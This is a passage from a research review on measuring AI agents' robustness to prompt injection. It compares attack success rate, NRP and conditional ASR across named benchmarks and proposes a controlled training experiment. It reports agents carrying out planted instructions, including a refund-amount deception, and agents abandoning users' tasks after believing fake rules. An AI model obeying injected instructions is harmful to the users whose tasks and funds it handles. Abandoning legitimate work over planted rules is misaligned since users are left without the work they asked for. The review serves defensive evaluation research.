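C is the amount of computation used to train the model, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the average lead of the newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

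Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became too small to distinguish from zero. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21.

They also tested the adjustment on a gap whose cause they knew. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, which gave the copies a lead over the originals similar to that of the newer models. When they trained the copies and the originals further on the same data, the lead disappeared.

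Another experiment suggests that leaked answers were not the main cause. The standard tests for two other question sets, ARC and HellaSwag, don't list the answer options. They measure which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models had no clear lead on these tests, but when the researchers rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice, the newer models had a large lead. The reverse change to MMLU removed their lead there. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than more knowledgeable.

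So much fine-tuning may have erased some real differences between models, but not all of them, since models trained with more computation still scored higher afterwards. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems presumably teaches a model some mathematics, so the newer models' lead on GSM8K was real, though older models could match it with the same training. The adjustment also needs plenty of suitable data, which may be expensive or private.

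The same method could test claims that robustness training made an agent more capable. Researchers would give the original agent and the robust one the same extra practice on harmless tasks like those in the benchmark, then compare their clean scores. AgentSafeEvo's large gain on ToolHop would be a good result to test this way. If the robust agent's lead disappeared, ordinary practice could have produced it. The extra practice might also weaken the agent's resistance to attacks, so researchers should measure ASR beforehand.

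### What a low attack success rate can mean

Like OS-BLIND's attack-avoidance score, attack success rate (ASR) doesn't distinguish an agent that resisted an attack from one that refused to work or couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example. It tested seven defences on five models. One defence was a version of CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from and lets only trusted sources set important ones, such as a payment amount. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 1.3%, the lowest of any defence, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 95.3% to 13.3%. A defence that stops an agent from issuing most refunds will also stop most fraudulent ones. The team wrote CaMeL's policies for their own benchmark, so a different version might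 do better.

Limits outside the model can also stop an attack. In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models, at 3.2%, but its runs often ended early because they reached a spending cap, so the researchers warn against reading the result as robustness. The 3.2% was also based on a language model's judgement, and a program that looked for concrete evidence of harm gave a rate of 11.4%.

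Refusals were rare in *INFUSE*, at 1% of runs or fewer for every model, and they usually left the user's task unfinished. In an earlier set of 37,836 runs, this happened in 98 of the 100 runs that the judge labelled as refusals. Some of these agents had recognised the injection, but others stopped work because they believed a fake business rule planted by the attacker, which may be what the attacker wanted.

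### Multiplying skill by safety

Since ASR ignores usefulness, some researchers combine it with a measure of completed work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, test agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They define Net Resilient Performance (NRP) as

NRP = attacked score × (1 − ASR)

An agent gets an NRP of zero if it refuses everything or obeys every attack. But practice at ordinary tasks can raise an agent's score under attack, and therefore its NRP, without making it any harder to hijack.

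Agents with very different attack success rates can also get nearly the same NRP. In the MCP Security Bench results, Llama 3.1 70B scored 28.7% and GPT-4o mini scored 29.8%. Attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time against Llama and 58.6% against GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4o mini completed almost twice as many tasks under attack, which offset the difference in the score. A company whose agent handles bank transfers would probably not consider the two equally safe.

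The NRP formula gives the share of runs in which the agent both completes the task and resists the attack only if the two are independent. With an attacked score of 60% and an ASR of 30%, NRP is 42%, but the actual share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. SCOPE avoids this problem by multiplying completion and safety within each run before averaging. The name NRP is also ambiguous, as Zhang and colleagues note that another benchmark, ASB, calculates it from the clean score.

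If AgentSafeEvo's combined scores on this benchmark are NRP, reversing the formula gives an attacked score of about 67% for the full method and 60% for the version with the lower ASR. On that reading, the second version was safer but completed less work.

### Two agents that swap places

Suppose Agent A completes 80% of its tasks when no attack is present, and Agent B completes 40%. Each then does 100 runs under attack:

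| Result of the run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, attack failed | 48 | 24 |
| Task completed, attack succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Task not completed, attack succeeded | 18 | 3 |
| Task not completed, attack failed | 22 | 61 |

The better agent depends on the metric:

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked score | 60% | 36% | A |
| Retention | 75% | 90% | B |
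| ASR | 30% | 15% | B |
| NRP | 42% | 30.6% | A |
| ASR among completed tasks | 20% | 33% | A |

Agent B has half the ASR of Agent A, but in 61 runs it completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Judging by its clean score, it would probably have failed most of those user tasks anyway. NRP is also too low for Agent A, which completed the task safely in 48% of runs, and too high for Agent B, which did so in 24%.

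The last metric comes from Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*. Their benchmark has 155 cases in which an attacker has tampered with an agent's skills (reusable packages of instructions and scripts) or with nearby files. Besides ordinary ASR, they report

conditional ASR = (runs with the task completed and the attack successful) / (runs with the task completed)

This excludes agents' failed tasks from the comparison, which reverses a real ranking. The table also shows the share of all 155 cases that each agent completed safely, calculated from the published counts.

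| Agent | Tasks completed | ASR | Conditional ASR | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 42.6% | 41.8% | 34.8% | 27.7% |
| Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 33.5% | 44.4% | 9.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 15.5% | 24.2% | 30.3% |

MiniMax-M2.7 looks safer than GPT-5.5 by ordinary attack success rate (ASR) but less safe by conditional ASR, which counts only completed tasks. Attacks succeeded in 12 of MiniMax-M2.7's 27 completed tasks and 23 of GPT-5.5's 66. That ten-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it doesn't establish that MiniMax-M2.7 is less resistant, but it does show that the model's lower ordinary ASR is weak evidence of better resistance.

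Conditional ASR is also biased, because an attack can affect which runs the metric includes. Suppose Agent A learns to return to the user's task after obeying an attacker, and so completes the 18 tasks it had previously abandoned after successful attacks. Its conditional ASR would rise from 20% to 38%, even though no additional attack had succeeded. The metric also compares agents on different tasks, since a weak agent probably completes mainly the easier ones.

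A better method is to run each task without an attack first, then count attacks only on the tasks the agent completed, as OSGuard did. Jin and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on 60 of their cases, both with and without attacks. It completed 50.0% of the tasks without attacks and 31.7% with them. In 8 of the 19 attacked runs that completed the task, the attack also succeeded, so completing a task doesn't show that the agent resisted the attack.

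The choice of metric can also change whether a defence appears to help. Jin and colleagues gave the same agent written safety guidance, which reduced successful attacks from 25 to 18 out of 60 and completed tasks from 20 to 15. The guidance helped as measured by ASR, but NRP fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.5%. Both changes are small enough to be partly due to chance.

### Do more capable models resist injection better?

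Zhang and colleagues found that stronger models were more vulnerable. Across their ten models, the attacked score and the attack success rate (ASR) correlated at about 0.8. They attribute this to stronger models' better tool use and instruction-following, which both the user's task and the attacker's task require. GPT-5 was an exception, with the second-highest attacked score but a below-average ASR.

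*INFUSE*, published in October 2026, found no such pattern. It gives agents 40 long tasks, such as fixing software or setting up a server, and plants one of 56 attacks in the files, settings or program output they read. The average ASR was 19.6%. The correlation between ASR and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, so the more capable models were slightly more resistant. But that comparison included only 16 models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.25. The correlation between ASR and the models' scores on the same tasks without attacks was close to zero.

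Individual models show why capability is a poor guide:

| Model | Clean score | Attacked score | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% | 13.8% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 65.0% | 63.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 94.3% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.8% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 92.5% | 69.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5 retained all of its ordinary performance under attack, yet more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded. It often treated a planted instruction as a legitimate step in its task, carried it out, and then finished what the user had asked for. Anyone looking only at retention would conclude that the attacks had no effect.

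Llama 3.2 3B was weak and easy to attack, unlike Command-R+ on AgentDojo, which was too weak to be useful to an attacker. Agents in *INFUSE* write shell commands, and some of the attacks need only one or two, so even a weak agent may manage them. Resistance also didn't consistently improve with model size. The larger Llama and Gemma models resisted attacks better than the smaller ones, but the larger Qwen models resisted them worse.

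The harness also affects the results. The researchers took 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had succeeded in their simple harness, and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some drop was likely because they had selected only successful attacks. The agents also completed few of the tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 20.5% in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, so some attacks probably failed for the same reasons as the tasks.

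Comparing a model before and after training is more informative than comparing different models. On 400 combinations of task and attack, Meta-SecAlign training reduced ASR from 25.8% to 11.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for a 70-billion-parameter one. ASR still needs a clean score for context, because the smaller model also became worse at ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and part of the drop in its ASR could come from that loss of skill.

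### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A good experiment would start with one model and train several copies in parallel:

- **The robust agent** trains on tasks with attacks.
- **The benign control** trains on the same tasks with the attacks removed.
- **The clutter control** trains on the same tasks with irrelevant text where the attacks would be, and no competing instructions.

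All the copies should have the same number of updates and a similar amount of practice. If the robust agent's tasks get harder as it improves, the controls' tasks should too.

Researchers should repeat the training for each version with different random seeds. Suppose the clean score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of two points. The difference between two averages then has a margin of error of about 4.5 points with three runs of each version, and about 2.9 points with five. A gain of four points, like SCOPE's from safe continuation, would exceed the second margin but not the first. Results also vary when the same agent is retested. Jin and colleagues tested one agent three times on 60 cases and counted 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks.

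The starting model also needs repeated tests. In the experiments by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, the undefended models may have had an unlucky run. Their average clean score was 95.3%, and it rose to 98.5% when the user's request was repeated. That gain looks like a benefit of instruction tracking, but the score also rose to 98.7% with untrusted text marked and to 98.0% with a filter that removes suspected injections, though these runs contained no injections to remove.

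Researchers should test the finished agents on one clean benchmark that resembles the training tasks and several that don't, including some with long, cluttered contexts and some with short questions. They should also test the agents against attackers that weren't used in training, and at least one that is trained against the finished agent.

Tests with new attackers should vary the kind of deception as well as the wording. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues describe an agent handling a refund for which the official record allows $899.99. A buyer can write "Issue a refund of $1,074.99", or falsely state that $1,074.99 is the authorised total. Their injection filter reduced the attack success rate to 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what to aim for, but only to 12.1% for false statements about the current situation. A test that used only direct commands would have made the filter look much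 better than it was.

For each agent, the researchers should report the clean score and ASR separately, with the four-way count of attacked runs used for Agents A and B. They should also say how many runs ended in a refusal or reached a limit. The possible results would point to different explanations:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The robust agent and both controls gain equally on clean tasks | Practice caused the gain, and the attacks added nothing to it |
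| The robust agent and the clutter control gain equally, and the benign control gains less | Varied or distracting text helped, whether or not it contained an attack |
| The robust agent gains more than both controls, mainly on unrelated tasks with long or cluttered contexts | Training against attacks improved instruction tracking |
| Clean scores rise only on the benchmark that resembles the training | Benchmark overlap explains the gain |
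| ASR falls equally in the robust agent and the benign control | Ordinary practice made attacks fail, so the attack training deserves no credit |
| ASR falls only in the robust agent, including against new attackers, and it completes more tasks safely | The agent learned to resist attacks |
| ASR falls, but the agent completes no more tasks safely | The agent refuses more often or has become less able |
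| ASR falls only against familiar attackers | The agent learned to recognise the training attacks |
| The versions differ no more than repeated runs of one version do | The experiment has not detected an effect |

Several of these results can occur together. In ARLAS, practice raised the clean score and attack training reduced the average attack success rate. If these measures had been combined into a single score, some of the benefit of practice would have appeared to come from the attack training.
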